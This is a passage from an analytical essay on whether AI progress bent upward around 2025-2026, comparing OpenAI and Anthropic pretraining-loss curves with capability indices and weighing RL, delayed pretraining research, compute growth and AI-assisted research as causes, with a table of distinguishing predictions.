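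The factor of seven reflects the slowness of the earlier period as much as the speed of the recent one. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 equals three and a half years of progress at the old rate of 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining then barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The old trend line therefore averages an early drop and a long plateau, and a forecaster who treated it as a law would have projected the plateau forward.

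The measurement may also be flawed. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small.

On 4 December, Anthropic answered with its own curve, which shows its loss falling over time, as OpenAI's does (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The levels of the two curves are not comparable because the companies use different data and split text differently. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on RL at all.

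RL now accounts for much of what models can do. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) finds that ECI scores among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss still rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from outside pretraining.

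The trends in loss and capability scores can bend at different times, as they did at OpenAI. The company's capability scores accelerated in 2024 while its loss was flat. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that in 2026 its loss broke from the trend, but the ECI and a similar METR index did not. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, so a model that gets much better at predicting single words may not improve as much at long chains of reasoning. Until someone confirms this or another explanation, forecasters have to choose which measure to use when judging whether the trend has bent.

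### Explanations that do not require AI researchers

A bend in a trend shows only that something changed, and several things changed around 2025. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) examines an earlier acceleration. It fits eight kinds of curve, including the hyperbola that runaway growth would produce, to four measures of capability and tests how well each curve predicts the performance of later models. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

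Agents in 2024 could do little research, so this bend almost certainly came from a new technique that people developed. Epoch AI adds that RL, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, and that their effects cannot be separated in the data. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and RL works best.

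The same technique may explain Anthropic's later bend. nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by splitting the ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread. The 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose slope roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, we would expect the leading company to be progressing at four times the original pace. Instead, each company's pace doubled once, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

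This explanation fits the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers, because a company catching up accelerates more than the field does. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The newer internal models are weak evidence against it, because they make a lasting change of slope more plausible than a single jump, but nostalgebraist also predicts a lasting change.

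An industry can appear to accelerate when none of its companies do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. The total grew faster because Anthropic's share of it increased, although each company had kept to its own trend.

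gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that a delay explains OpenAI's loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people made steady progress on algorithms, but the improvements did not show up in a model until OpenAI fixed its pretraining. It could then apply them all together and use the compute it had accumulated. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation should have to be better than this one.

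The timing of the start of the bend supports gw. The research behind a model released in February or March 2026 took place in the preceding months, and even in March, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than a quarter of the two- to four-hour tasks they received. AI could have contributed more to the models that followed. The backlog of delayed research from 2024 and 2025 is also finite, so it will no longer be a good explanation if loss is still falling at 0.156 a year at the end of 2027.

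### Which measurements would separate the causes

The table summarises the explanations' different predictions, which follow from how each mechanism works. In practice, several mechanisms may operate together.

| Cause of the bend | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL for reasoning reaches a company | No change | Slope rises once | New slope stays constant |
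| Delayed pretraining research arrives at once | Falls fast | Rises faster for a while | Returns towards the old pace |
| Training compute grows faster | Falls faster | Rises faster | Follows spending on chips |
| AI speeds up research | Falls faster if AI helps with pretraining | Rises faster | Slope keeps rising as long as AI's contribution grows fast enough |

The first row shows why it helps to publish loss and capability scores for the same models, as both companies have begun to do. RL cannot change pretraining loss, so it can't have caused OpenAI's 2026 bend, but it could have caused Anthropic's bend in the AECI. The last column will take more time to judge, because a lasting change of slope and a slope that keeps rising look alike for the first year, and Anthropic's new trend is only about a year old.

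Knowing when staff could first use each model would help sooner. METR plotted models by the date most Anthropic employees could use them, which may be well before the public release, if there is one. If AI causes the acceleration, progress should speed up some time after staff get a better model. dprkay expects that delay to be fairly long, because better tools first have to speed up research, and the results then have to go into the next model. An acceleration that begins before a strong internal model is available must have another cause.

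Data on inputs are just as important. OpenAI's November report covers how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run and how spending on agents compares with the cost of staff. Testing Cotra's inference would also require data on how fast experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency at fixed compute grew over the same months. If efficiency growth had not accelerated, there would be no acceleration to explain with the second and third steps of the calculation. METR saw various such metrics at Anthropic, but the public version of its assessment omits most of them.

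None of these records shows what would have happened without AI. Measuring that would take experiments like those Cunningham and colleagues propose, which vary a team's staff, compute or AI labour. The trouble with METR's second developer study suggests that limiting a team's AI use may be easier than removing AI completely. Surveys would be more informative if companies used larger samples, more neutral framing and finer answer options, as METR suggested to Anthropic.

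The "expenditure horizon" (METR, 2026) compares AI agents and people on the same research problem. It is the budget at which people overtake agents. Agents currently make faster progress than people on a small budget and slower progress on a large one, because their returns diminish sooner, as they did when agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT. Unlike a survey, the measure does not depend on people's impressions of their own productivity, and it bears directly on whether returns estimated from human research apply to AI. If agents come to make faster progress at every budget, the horizon will no longer exist. According to METR, once this is true of all the main kinds of AI research, AI research will be automated by many definitions.
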